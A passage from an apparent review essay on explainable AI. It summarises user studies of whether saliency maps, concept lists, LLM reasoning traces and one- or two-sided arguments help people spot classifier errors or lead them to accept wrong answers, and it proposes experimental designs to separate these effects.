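|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

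The second row is more convincing than the first, because students who see the snow highlighted will naturally mention snow. But the fall in trust could have other causes. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and people who get the same question again after seeing new material may guess that the researcher expects a new answer. The students also had good reason to distrust the classifier before they saw an explanation, since two of its ten labels were wrong, and 17 of the 27 already did not trust it.

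Someone who knew the animals could find the two errors without help. The explanations showed why the errors occurred and that the eight right answers depended on the same bad rule. A wolf in snow and a husky in snow should get much the same explanation, since the classifier labels both as wolves because of the snow. The explanation therefore shows that the classifier is unreliable, but a user still has to recognise the animal to know which decisions are wrong.

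Explanations that reveal errors can be valuable when the decisions look good. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that sorted online posts. The original scored 94.0% on test posts from the same source as its training data, while a version cleaned of many features that do not generalise scored 88.6%. On a separate collection of texts about religion, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%. Crowdworkers who saw explanations from both were good at choosing the one that would do better in the real world, whereas someone going by the first test would have chosen the wrong one.

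### The same decisions with different explanations

If an experimenter keeps the decisions the same and changes only the explanations, any difference in users' opinion of the system must come from the explanations. Teso and Kersting (2018) did this in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* with a toy problem and 17 undergraduates from an introductory deep learning course. The students watched a system learn to classify black-and-white images of three by three pixels. They knew the correct rule, that an image is positive if both top corners are white.

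All three sessions had five rounds and used the same images and classifications. The classifications were wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. One session had no explanations. In another, the system highlighted the two pixels that counted most, which were the two top corners in the last two rounds. In the remaining session, the highlighted pixels never settled on the corners, so the explanations showed a wrong rule even when the classifications were right. The table gives the number of students who answered "yes" to each question, calculated from the published percentages.

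| Explanations | The system learned to classify correctly | The system learned the correct rule | Would like to check ten more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 17 | 6 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Ended with the correct rule | 13 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Kept showing a wrong rule | 5 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 7 of 17 |

The number of students who believed that the system had learned to classify correctly fell from 11 to 5 when the explanations showed a wrong rule. Students who went by the classifications alone would have given the same answers in all three sessions. Fewer students wanted to check more images, which Teso and Kersting take as a sign that the students were confident in their distrust. The students' inference was sensible, since a system that gets two images right by a wrong rule will probably fail on others.

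The sample of 17 students was very small, and each student went through all three sessions, which made the contrast between the sessions hard to miss. The students also knew the exact rule, so they could judge the explanations against a perfect standard, which users of real systems hardly ever have.

*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment with a task that anyone can do. Sixty students reviewed 40 photographs that a simulated system had labelled "cat" or "dog". The researchers fixed the system's accuracy at 70% or 95%. Some students saw no explanations, some saw boxes around meaningful features such as eyes, ears and paws, and the rest saw boxes around the background or nondescript patches of fur. The researchers drew the boxes by hand and revised them until test viewers agreed on which ones made sense.

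Afterwards, the students predicted whether the system would correctly classify each of 50 new photographs, and then estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen the meaningless boxes predicted fewer correct classifications than either of the other groups. Their direct estimates were also significantly lower than those of students who had seen no explanations. This happened at both levels of accuracy. Meaningful boxes did not make students overestimate the system's accuracy.

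Meaningless explanations lowered perceived accuracy while actual accuracy stayed the same, even though the students could check every label for themselves. This is good evidence that an explanation can change what users think of a system's decisions, but not that the explanation revealed an error, because the system with the meaningless boxes made no more errors than the others. Nourani and colleagues point out that a meaningless-looking explanation may still be faithful, since a classifier could be relying on the grass behind a dog. With a real classifier, that would be a reason to expect failures on other photographs, so the students' reasoning might have been useful outside the experiment.

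The students also rated how well each box explained the label, which gives a weak test of whether wrong decisions lower the ratings of explanations. Average ratings did not differ significantly between the more and less accurate systems (p = .08), but the systems differed in only a quarter of their labels. If each wrong label had lowered the rating of its explanation by a full point on the five-point scale, the averages would have differed by 0.25 points. About 40 students rated boxes, too few to detect a difference that small reliably.

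### Predicting the AI's mistakes

A user who thinks less of a system after seeing odd explanations may still not know which of its decisions are wrong. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, tested whether explanations help people anticipate particular mistakes. They told participants that a robot, actually an image classifier, had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. Participants then guessed which of two labels the robot would give each photograph. When the robot was wrong, the two labels were the true one and the robot's. Participants were never told which label the robot chose or whether their guesses were right.

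In this design, participants did not know the decision, so they could not judge an explanation by whether the decision looked right. If a saliency map changed their guess, the change came from what the map showed.

Without explanations, people tend to expect the AI to classify as they would. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection and connect it with psychological research on how people predict one another. When we know little about someone's beliefs, we start from our own. Most people recognise everyday objects easily, so they expect the AI to get them right. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, which used a similar task, participants without explanations guessed that the AI would choose the true label in 73% of trials. The AI had done so for only 30 of the 89 photographs.

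The final sample in the 2021 study was 631 people. Each person judged 150 photographs, and the robot was wrong on 100 of them. Someone who knew every true label and always projected their own answer onto the robot would predict all of its right answers and none of its mistakes. Participants who saw no explanations came fairly close, predicting 85.3% of the right answers and 32.5% of the mistakes. A group that saw saliency maps and helpful example images predicted 78.9% of the right answers and 44.0% of the mistakes.

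The maps were what improved participants' predictions of mistakes. Well-chosen examples helped them predict right answers better than random examples did, but made no significant difference to their predictions of mistakes. In one photograph, the robot labelled a barn "flagpole", and the map gives more weight to the weathervane than to the building. A participant who would have looked at the building can see from the map that the robot's label was based more on something else.

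*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* turns this comparison into a formula. For each possible label, the user's belief that the AI chose it is

prior × fit, divided by the sum of prior × fit over all the labels.

The prior is how likely she would think the label without a map. The fit depends on the similarity *s*, between 0 and 1, of the map on the screen to the map she would draw herself to justify that label:

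fit = *λ* × exp(−*λ*(1 − *s*)).

The number *λ* sets how sharply the fit falls as the maps become less alike. Suppose a user is 90% sure that the robot will say "barn". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the one she would draw for a barn and 0.8 to the one she would draw for a flagpole, and *λ* is 5. The fit for "barn" is then 8% of the fit for "flagpole", and her belief that the robot said "flagpole" rises from 10% to 58%. She can conclude that the robot made a different decision without changing her mind about the barn.

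To test the formula, the researchers asked other participants to mark the regions they thought important for each label. The formula's predictions correlated strongly with people's guesses across photographs (.86) and were more accurate than those of a version that ignored the maps. The theory is therefore a plausible account of how people read saliency maps.

It is less clear whether the maps help people pick out the wrong decisions. In the 2021 study, the maps multiplied the odds that participants expected a mistake by about 1.5 when the robot was wrong and by about 1.8 when it was right, as calculated from the published regression coefficients. This looks like general suspicion of the robot, which helped in the experiment because two thirds of the robot's answers were wrong. Participants with the full set of explanations were 11.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting mistakes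 and 6.4 points less accurate at predicting right answers. At those rates, explanations improve prediction overall only if the AI is wrong in more than 36% of cases.

The later experiment was more favourable. Maps raised the share of correct guesses by 14 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by only about 3 points when it was right, so they helped people tell the two cases apart. But for 33 of the 89 photographs, participants guessed less accurately with the map than without it.

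In everyday use, the user can usually see the decision. A user who sees "flagpole" under a picture of a barn can tell the label is wrong without a map. Yang and colleagues found that maps helped people anticipate mistakes mainly in familiar categories, where users would be most likely to notice the mistakes from the label alone.

### Wrong features behind a right decision

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users can see both a classifier's decision and the evidence for it. Their classifiers first detect a few named features, called concepts, and then calculate the label from those features alone. The list of detected features is therefore part of the calculation, unlike a map that a separate method draws afterwards. If the model misses a striped chest, it may give the wrong species, but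 it may also give the right one because the other features can outweigh the mistake.

In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified photographs of the two sparrow species from the start of this section. Each model used six features, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. The researchers assigned participants to one of four conditions:

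- no help from the model
- the model's label only
- the label and the six features, each marked as detected or not detected
- the same display, with features that participants could switch on or off to see whether the label changed

Everyone classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Participants got no feedback.

The emails provide the most direct support for the view. When the model was wrong, participants who saw only its label answered correctly 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw the features. There were only two possible answers, so a correct answer meant rejecting the model's label, and participants did this more often when they could also see the features. The result is fragile, because the p-value was .047 and each participant saw only two emails that the model got wrong.

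The researchers found no significant improvement on the sparrows that the model had misclassified, though these should have been an even better case, since anyone can check for stripes. Noticing that a feature is wrong may not be enough. People know from experience what a suspicious email looks like, so they may recognise when the listed features don't justify the label. Someone new to sparrows may see the stripes and still not know whether they should outweigh the other five features.

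In an exploratory analysis of the bird experiment, Bogani and colleagues found that wrong features could also lead users to reject a correct label. They took only the trials in which the model's label was correct and counted the features it had detected wrongly, which never numbered more than two. Among participants who could see the features but not change them, each additional wrong feature multiplied the odds of accepting the correct label by 0.72. These participants accepted correct labels about 90% of the time, and from that baseline one wrong feature would lower acceptance to roughly 87% and two would lower it to 82%.

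In the group that could correct the features, wrong features seemed to have almost no effect on whether participants accepted a right label (the paper gives the odds ratio as 1.12 in one place and 1.21 in another). Participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected features and 5% of the correctly detected ones, so they were mostly correcting real mistakes. A user who switches on "striped chest" and sees that the label stays the same learns that the mistake made no difference, instead of having to guess how much it mattered.

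The analysis needs confirmation. The difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = .042), and the effect of wrong features was not significant in either group alone. The researchers left the emails out of the analysis because, when two researchers checked the features by hand, they initially agreed on only 74% of the email features, compared with 90% for the birds.

Correcting the features didn't raise people's opinion of the model. About a third of those who could change features never did. The rest agreed less than the label-only group that the system can do the task better than a novice, with median ratings of 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for birds on a scale from 1 to 7. This was one of eight questions about trust, and people who choose to change features may be more critical to begin with. Still, a user can apparently become more sceptical of a system's abilities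 without rejecting its right answers.

### What users must know and explanations must show

An explanation can reveal an error only if the user knows what good evidence looks like. Lay people know this in some subjects. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowdworkers to look at explanations from the worse text classifier and delete words that it should not use. In one version of the task, they removed 200 words on average, and at least half of the workers had chosen 174 of these. The classifier became more accurate on the separate collection of religious texts, although the workers had never seen that collection and knew nothing about machine learning. Lay people probably could not do the same with chest X-rays. Even in a familiar subject, a classifier may use a valid clue that people overlook, and then a user who trusts her own idea of good evidence will doubt a correct decision.

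The explanation also has to look worse when the decision is wrong. If the maps for right decisions look as strange as those for wrong ones, a user who reacts to strangeness will doubt both equally. The failures that Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 suggest that explanation methods cannot always be relied on to show this difference.

The view also cannot explain why people in the fact-checking experiment gave lower ratings to a sentence that only repeated a wrong verdict. And not every wrong decision comes with evidence that looks out of place. For the pot pie labelled "lemon", the highlighted pulp was what a person would expect for a lemon, so a user who compared the two would find a match and have less reason to doubt the label than before.

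## The view that explanations hide errors from users who have not seen them

Explanations can make a wrong decision more believable, as the highlighted lemon pulp did for the mislabelled pot pie. On this view, users reject both the decision and its explanation only if they already have a reason for doubt, such as knowing the right answer. Other users find the explanation sensible and become more confident in the wrong decision.

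On this view, the correlation between doubting a decision and rejecting its explanation would be real but misleading. Suppose 100 people see the same wrong diagnosis with a well-written explanation. Thirty are specialists who recognise the mistake and rate the explanation badly. The other seventy might have doubted the diagnosis if they had seen it alone, but the explanation reassures them and they rate it well. A researcher would find a strong correlation between doubt and rejection, even though the explanation had made most of the group worse at judging the diagnosis.

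### How a plausible reason raises confidence

People are usually right to believe a claim more after hearing a good reason for it, because good reasons are easier to find for true claims than for false ones. Suppose half of a system's answers are right, and a user assumes that it can give convincing reasons for 90% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, she would expect 45 right ones and 15 wrong ones to come with convincing reasons. Seeing such reasons should therefore raise her confidence in an answer from 50% to 75% (45 out of 60).

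Her assumption is wrong if the system can argue equally well for right and wrong answers, as ChatGPT was asked to do in the experiment by Pafla and colleagues. If 90% of wrong answers also come with convincing reasons, those reasons are no evidence that an answer is right, and her confidence should stay at 50%. It is now 25 points too high, and she can't tell this from the explanation.

An explanation is much less likely to mislead a user who has strong grounds for doubt. If she is 95% sure that the answer is wrong before she reads the reasons, then under the same assumptions, reading them raises her confidence in the answer only from 5% to about 14%. She will still reject it, and she may well call the reasons bad. If she can check the answer herself, by doing the sum or looking at the bird, she does not need the reasons to decide.

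In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) cite psychological research in which giving an explanation for a hypothesis increased people's confidence in it. AI models that judge other models' answers have a similar weakness. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that these judges on average rejected fewer wrong answers when the answers came with a plausible explanation.

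### Wrong labels that people could check

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, participants could check every decision at a glance. They used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate a neural network's labels for handwritten digits. One group saw three similar digits from the training data, the same kind of explanation as in Ford and Keane's experiment. The comparison group saw three unrelated digits, so that the two screens looked alike.

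In the first experiment, with 165 participants and error rates of 3%, 30% or 60%, the similar examples raised the average rating of wrong labels from 1.62 to 1.82. In the second experiment, with 184 participants and error rates between 4% and 28%, they raised it from 1.24 to 1.40. Both differences were statistically significant. The examples did not significantly change the ratings of right labels.

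However, the averages were below 2, so people still saw most of the errors. The network's mistakes were all near misses. In one case it had classified a 6 as a 0, and the examples were zeros that looked like sixes. The researchers suggest that such examples show that the network was working consistently from mislabelled data. A participant who rates the label 2 instead of 1 may therefore find the mistake understandable without believing that the 6 is a 0.

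Participants who saw more errors were also more lenient about each one. In the first experiment, the average rating of wrong labels was 1.23 when 3% of the labels were wrong, 1.93 at 30% and 1.99 at 60%. The difference is more than three times as large as the effect of the examples, but the choice of images may have contributed to it. With 30 images, an error rate of 3% means a single wrong label, which may have been unusually obvious.

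Trust in the system was significantly lower at error rates of 30% and 60% than at 3%. The examples made individual mistakes look slightly better but had no significant effect on trust.

### Radiologists with limited information

Experts can also be unable to check a decision. Gallée and colleagues asked six radiologists to assess 36 lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, using a model that scored each nodule's malignancy from 1 to 5. For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the model's score. For another 12, they also saw its ratings of visible features, such as how round the nodule was and how sharp its margin. For the remaining 12, they saw these ratings and a typical example image for each feature. Half of the model's predictions were wrong, although it had reached 93% accuracy in earlier tests.

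The radiologists were on average "rather confident" in the model's correct predictions, however much explanation they saw. Their confidence in its wrong predictions tended to rise with the amount of explanation. When the model was right, their own diagnoses became more accurate as explanations were added. When it was wrong, feature ratings alone made little difference, but diagnoses were less accurate when the radiologists also saw the example images. Five of the six radiologists nevertheless said the feature ratings had helped them determine malignancy, and three said the same of the images.

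Four of the radiologists had more than nine years' experience, but they had only a single flat image, without the three-dimensional view and patient information they normally use. Gallée and colleagues suggest that this made them less sure of themselves and more willing to follow a prediction that came with an explanation. If so, experts who lack their usual information can be as vulnerable to a persuasive explanation as laypeople.

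The study is too small to be strong evidence. Each amount of explanation was paired with only six wrong predictions, and the nodules differed from one amount to the next. The nodules with the fullest explanations may have been harder to diagnose, or the model's mistakes about them may have been harder to spot.

### Distrust when half the answers are wrong

Pafla and colleagues found that participants who distrusted the AI tended to perform better, which seems to support this view more directly. Participants who were less satisfied with the explanations also judged the answers more accurately, with a correlation of −0.25. Perhaps the trusting participants found the explanations convincing and overlooked the errors.

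This result is hard to apply elsewhere because the AI's accuracy was fixed at 50%. Participants accepted 71% of the answers although only half were right, so most of them could have done better by being more suspicious. A typical user, based roughly on the experiment's averages, accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 52% of wrong ones. A more sceptical user might accept 85% of right answers and reject 75% of wrong ones. The table shows how often each would judge an answer correctly.

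| Accuracy of the AI | Typical user | Sceptical user |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.5% | 80% |
| 90% | 90.7% | 84% |

Sceptical users do better than trusting users when half of the AI's answers are wrong, but worse when only one in ten is wrong. If the AI had been more accurate, trust and performance could therefore have been positively correlated among the same people.

The correlation could also arise because noticing errors lowers trust, even if the explanations hid nothing. Participants rated their trust and satisfaction after judging all eight answers, so those who had noticed that four were wrong had more reason to distrust the AI than those who had noticed none.

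A comparison with participants who saw no explanations avoids this problem, because the type of explanation did not depend on how well people were doing. Participants who read ChatGPT's explanations judged 81 of 120 answers correctly, compared with 87 of 120 for those who judged the same answers without explanations. On the saliency-map questions, participants judged 92 of 128 answers correctly with maps drawn by people and 95 of 120 without maps. Maps made with integrated gradients had the lowest ratings for helpfulness but the best performance, at 97 of 120. Pafla and colleagues speculate that these maps made participants examine the answers more carefully, but the improvement over having no maps was only two correct judgments.

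None of these differences was statistically significant, so the study does not show that explanations hid errors. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that it was too small to detect or rule out effects of the size that earlier research had found, so a modest effect remains possible. Participants could also check each answer against the passage, which gave the explanations less opportunity to mislead them.

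### Answers that participants could not check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried to remove that possibility. They recruited high school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and could earn a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

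The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out a long reasoning trace, its chain of thought, before answering. The researchers assigned 25 participants to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with the full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, written by another model
- the answer with an argument for it, also written by another model
- the answer with arguments for and against it

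To produce the one-sided argument, the researchers gave the model DeepSeek V3 the problem and R1's answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct. This tests persuasion well because the model had to defend wrong answers as well as right ones. The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers that participants accepted, and the difference between the two.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
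|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade users to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only for the one-sided argument, and only weakly. It raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, which could easily be chance with around 100 wrong answers in each condition. The traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. Participants who saw a trace were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones than those who saw only the answer.

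The paper measures "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share was highest without any explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided argument and 41.9% for the trace. But the share can fall even when users accept more errors. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, participants would accept 60 right and 54 wrong ones without an explanation. With the one-sided argument, they would accept 74 right and 58 wrong ones, which is four more errors. If each of those errors could harm a patient, the number of errors matters more than the share.

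*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes another experiment, which gives some support to the idea that persuasive explanations increase acceptance without improving judgment. Explanations written by a language model appeared to increase people's average reliance on AI predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate. Fewer participants outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral ones or the prediction alone.

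### Participants who knew the answer and those who did not

Before showing the AI's answer, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew the solution immediately, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. Those who said they knew it then had to give their own answer. The table shows how often participants in each group correctly judged whether the AI was right.

| Shown with the answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
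|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Participants who knew the solution did best without an explanation, as one would expect of people who can compare the AI's answer with their own. This fits Celar and Byrne's finding that people's knowledge of a subject changes how they respond to explanations. But few participants claimed to know a solution, so the first column is unreliable. Percentages like 61.5 and 76.9 would result from 8 and 10 correct judgments out of 13.

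The other participants judged more accurately with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone. This counts against the view that explanations hide errors from people who cannot check them, but does not refute it. Overall accuracy can improve when people accept more right answers, even if they also accept more wrong ones, and the published figures do not separate the two by familiarity. The participants without an explanation also did slightly worse than chance, probably through bad luck, which makes every explanation look better by comparison.

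The one-sided argument barely helped participants who could not solve the problem. They judged 51.2% of the answers correctly, about the same as guessing, and 53.6% of the answers they accepted were wrong. These participants are the closest match to the users the view describes, but they did no worse than participants who saw no explanation.

### Explanations that participants called helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. Yet a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after seeing only the problem and the answer, so they had no connection with R1's computations. R1 wrote the traces itself before answering, although even these may not describe its computations faithfully.

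Here too, participants tended to reject the explanations of answers they doubted. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they called the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. They also judged answers less accurately when they called the trace helpful, with 55.8% of their judgments correct compared with 66.7%. These percentages imply that they accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they called the trace helpful, and 53% and 22% when they did not. Participants who found a trace helpful therefore hardly distinguished between right and wrong answers.

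The other conditions complicate what looks like strong support for the view. With one-sided arguments, participants judged 59.6% of the answers correctly when they called the argument helpful and 50.0% when they did not. With arguments for and against, the figures were 64.0% and 50.9%. Participants judged answers less accurately when they were satisfied with a trace but more accurately when they were satisfied with either kind of argument, so there is no general rule that people who like an explanation overlook the error.

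Participants decided whether the answer was right before rating the explanation. The figures could therefore come from people who called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

### Reasons for and against an answer

If a one-sided argument misleads people because they see no counterargument, adding one should help. Palod and colleagues compare this with peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths and weaknesses before deciding. They told a model to write up to 250 words on why each answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect, without saying which it was.

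Participants who saw both arguments accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate in any condition, and still accepted more right answers than participants who saw no explanation. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument as with both arguments (p = .017). No other condition differed significantly from the two-sided one on this measure. The odds of a correct judgment were 28% lower without an explanation than with both arguments (p = .032).

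Participants who saw the reasoning trace distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as those who saw the two-sided explanation, although Palod and colleagues say that only the two-sided explanation really improved this ability. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was 21.0 points with the trace and 20.8 with the two-sided explanation. Participants who saw the two-sided explanation were simply more cautious and accepted both right and wrong answers about seven points less often. This caution is useful when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as in many medical decisions, but it is a drawback when users must accept right answers quickly.

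The objections to a right answer can be quite weak. In one example, the AI had correctly solved an integral by using its symmetry. The argument against the answer listed possible mistakes, such as misapplying the symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong, but did not identify one in the solution. A careful reader might count the lack of a concrete objection in the answer's favour, while a less confident reader might only notice that integrals are easy to get wrong. Participants who said they knew the solution were right 61.5% of the time with two-sided explanations and 80.0% with no explanation. The objections may have made some of them doubt what they knew, but the groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

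### What average effects leave open

Someone who thinks explanations reveal errors can reply that many people in these experiments did notice them. Participants rejected 46% of the wrong answers that came with a reasoning trace, and Pafla and colleagues' participants recognised just over half of theirs. Explanations also cannot account for most of the errors that people missed, since Palod and colleagues' participants accepted 54% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation.

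An average can also conceal opposite effects on different people. Suppose 100 people see a wrong answer without an explanation and 54 accept it. With an explanation, 15 of those 54 might notice the error, while 15 of the other 46 might be persuaded to accept the answer. The total would still be 54. Palod and colleagues found almost no change in acceptance when they showed people reasoning traces, but each participant saw only one condition, so nobody knows whether the traces affected no one or revealed the error to some people and misled others.

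The reply is a good answer to the claim that explanations generally hide errors from people who have no prior doubt. The evidence for that claim is a small study of radiologists, slightly more lenient ratings of obvious mistakes, and a four-point difference that could be due to chance. But it does not show that explanations protect these users. If an explanation helps 15 people and misleads 15 others, as many people act on the wrong answer as would have without it.

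The reply also does not refute the finding that participants accepted more wrong answers when they saw only the argument in favour than when they saw both sides. The rejections it cites come from people who found some reason for doubt, in the explanation or elsewhere. People who found none may sincerely report that the explanation was helpful, as the radiologists did, and their ratings do not indicate that the decision was wrong.

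## How experiments can tell the causes apart

Doubt about a decision and a low rating of its explanation can occur together even if neither affects the other. Researchers have to rule this out before they can accept any of the three views.

### Correlation without influence

A difficult picture can both lead a classifier to the wrong label and make its saliency map look odd. Suppose a bird classifier labels 100 clear photographs and 100 blurry ones, and gets 10 of the clear ones and 40 of the blurry ones wrong. A user spots every mistake. She also finds the saliency map odd for 20% of the clear photographs and 60% of the blurry ones, regardless of the label. She will then reject the maps for 26 of the 50 wrong labels (52%) and 54 of the 150 right ones (36%). Her ratings of the maps correlate with her doubts about the labels, although the labels did not influence those ratings. The correlation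 disappears among the blurry photographs, where she rejects 60% of the maps whether the label is right or wrong.

Expertise can have a similar effect across people. An ornithologist may see that a label is wrong and, separately, that the map highlights a part of the bird that doesn't help identify the species. A beginner may notice neither. In a group of ornithologists and beginners, the people who doubt the label will mostly be the people who reject the map, even if the ornithologists would have rejected the same map next to a correct label.

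Some people are also more suspicious than others. If one participant rates every decision and every explanation 2 out of 7 and another rates them all 6, the decision ratings correlate perfectly with the explanation ratings, but neither participant has reacted to any particular decision.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether distrust helps people when an AI misclassifies. Their 131 participants sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Participants first worked alone and then, in a later session, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made up the advice, which was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, and finally 90% again. They told both groups that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. They also told one group to stay cautious and decide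 for themselves when to rely on the advice.

The researchers measured performance with d′, a measure of how well people tell two categories apart regardless of which answer they favour. Advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the cautioned group and 0.89 in the other group. When the advice was wrong, d′ fell by 0.64 and 0.68 respectively, but this difference was too small to be evidence that the warning helped. When the advice was right, the cautioned group gained slightly less (1.4 against 1.5), and this difference was more reliable. The warning therefore reduced the benefit of right advice slightly and did little to protect participants from wrong advice.

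These experiments did not include explanations, but if suspicion lowers ratings of explanations in the same indiscriminate way, comparing suspicious and trusting users will show a correlation unrelated to detecting errors. Suspicion can also grow during a study. Participants' trust fell when the advice got much worse and did not recover when the advice improved, although their performance recovered. A user who has just seen several errors may give the next explanation a lower rating even if the decision is right, so researchers should vary the order of the cases.

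Participants may also answer a question about the explanation with their opinion of the decision. In an experiment on offensive tweets, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) compared a classifier that was right 97% of the time with another, trained on reversed labels, that was right 3% of the time. The two are equally predictable, since anyone who notices that the second is almost always wrong can expect the opposite answer. Yet participants who saw no explanations gave the good classifier an average of 3.2 for predictability and the reversed one 2.1. They seem to have rated partly how often they agreed with the classifier.

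The wording of a question can also lead participants to rate a bad explanation highly. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 doctors and medical students chest X-rays and an AI's suggestion of what each one showed. The participants rated how useful the explanation was "in helping you decide whether the AI was right or wrong". When they rightly disagreed with the AI, they rated less correct saliency maps as more useful. This makes sense, because a map that highlights an irrelevant part of the lung can help a doctor see that the suggestion is wrong. If the researchers had asked whether the map was correct, the same doctor might have given it the lowest mark. To avoid this ambiguity, a study would have to ask separately whether the explanation was true, convincing and helpful.

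### Four combinations of decision and explanation

If wrong decisions always come with faulty explanations in an experiment, researchers cannot tell which of the two users reacted to, even when the questions are clear. They can separate the two by pairing both right and wrong decisions with both sound and faulty explanations. Here, an explanation is sound if what it states about the case is true and relevant to the decision, and faulty otherwise. The table shows how users would be expected to respond under each view.

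| Decision and explanation | Users judge the explanation by the decision | The explanation reveals errors | Explanations hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision, sound explanation | Accept both | Accept both | Accept both |
| Right decision, faulty explanation | Accept the decision and rate the explanation well | Notice the fault and start to doubt the decision | Accept both, unless the fault is obvious |
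| Wrong decision, sound explanation | Reject the explanation if they doubt the decision | Rate the explanation well and get no help in finding the error | Accept the decision more often than without an explanation, unless they already doubt it |
| Wrong decision, faulty explanation | Reject the explanation if they doubt the decision | Notice the fault and, through it, the error | Accept both, unless the fault is obvious or they already have doubts |

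The last row does little to separate the first two views, because a user who rejects both a wrong decision and its faulty explanation could have started with either one. The two middle rows separate them much better. If users rate a faulty explanation well whenever the decision is right, they are probably judging the explanation by the decision. If the fault makes them doubt a right decision, the explanation is influencing their view of the decision.

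When a decision is wrong but its explanation is sound, the prediction depends on what the user already knows. A user who is sure of the right answer has no reason to reject the explanation unless she is judging it by the decision. The third view describes a user who does not know the answer, and a researcher can test whether she accepts the error more often than someone who saw no explanation. Both views could therefore be right about different users.

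### Why sound explanations of wrong decisions are hard to build

Experimenters can fairly easily attach a faulty explanation to a correct decision. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4o name a building's architectural style and write an explanation that did not match that style.

The opposite combination, a sound explanation of a wrong decision, is much harder to produce because true premises cannot prove a false conclusion. The explanation can only make the decision look likely. For the herring gull labelled "albatross", an explanation could say that the bird is a large seabird with long wings, flying over open water. All of this is true and relevant, but it does not rule out a gull.

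Classifiers seldom produce such good explanations of their errors. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists assess 160 X-rays with the AI's suggestions and explanations. They then selected 80 of these, aiming for an even spread of explanation quality. The explanations of wrong suggestions still scored much lower than those of right ones.

A researcher could instead keep a sound explanation of a correct label and replace the label with a wrong one. The screen might then show the label "albatross" above an explanation that the bird has the pink legs and pale grey back of a herring gull. A user might reject this explanation only because it contradicts the label, so the swap introduces a new fault even though every statement in the explanation is still true.

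The number of studies that have used this combination depends on what counts as a correct explanation. Spitzer and colleagues sort earlier research into the same four groups and list ten studies with wrong advice and correct explanations, but only three with right advice and incorrect explanations. In their own experiment, however, an explanation counts as correct if it fits the AI's advice, even if the advice doesn't fit the picture. A description of Art Deco features is therefore a correct explanation of the label "Art Deco" even if the building is Art Nouveau and has none of those features. If they sorted the earlier studies the same way, some of the ten may have used explanations that misdescribed the case.

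### Faulty explanations of right decisions

Spitzer and colleagues split 160 people into four groups of 40. In the main task, each person classified twelve buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Three groups received advice that was always right, so a wrong answer in these groups meant rejecting a right decision. Two of the three also saw an explanation, either sound or faulty.

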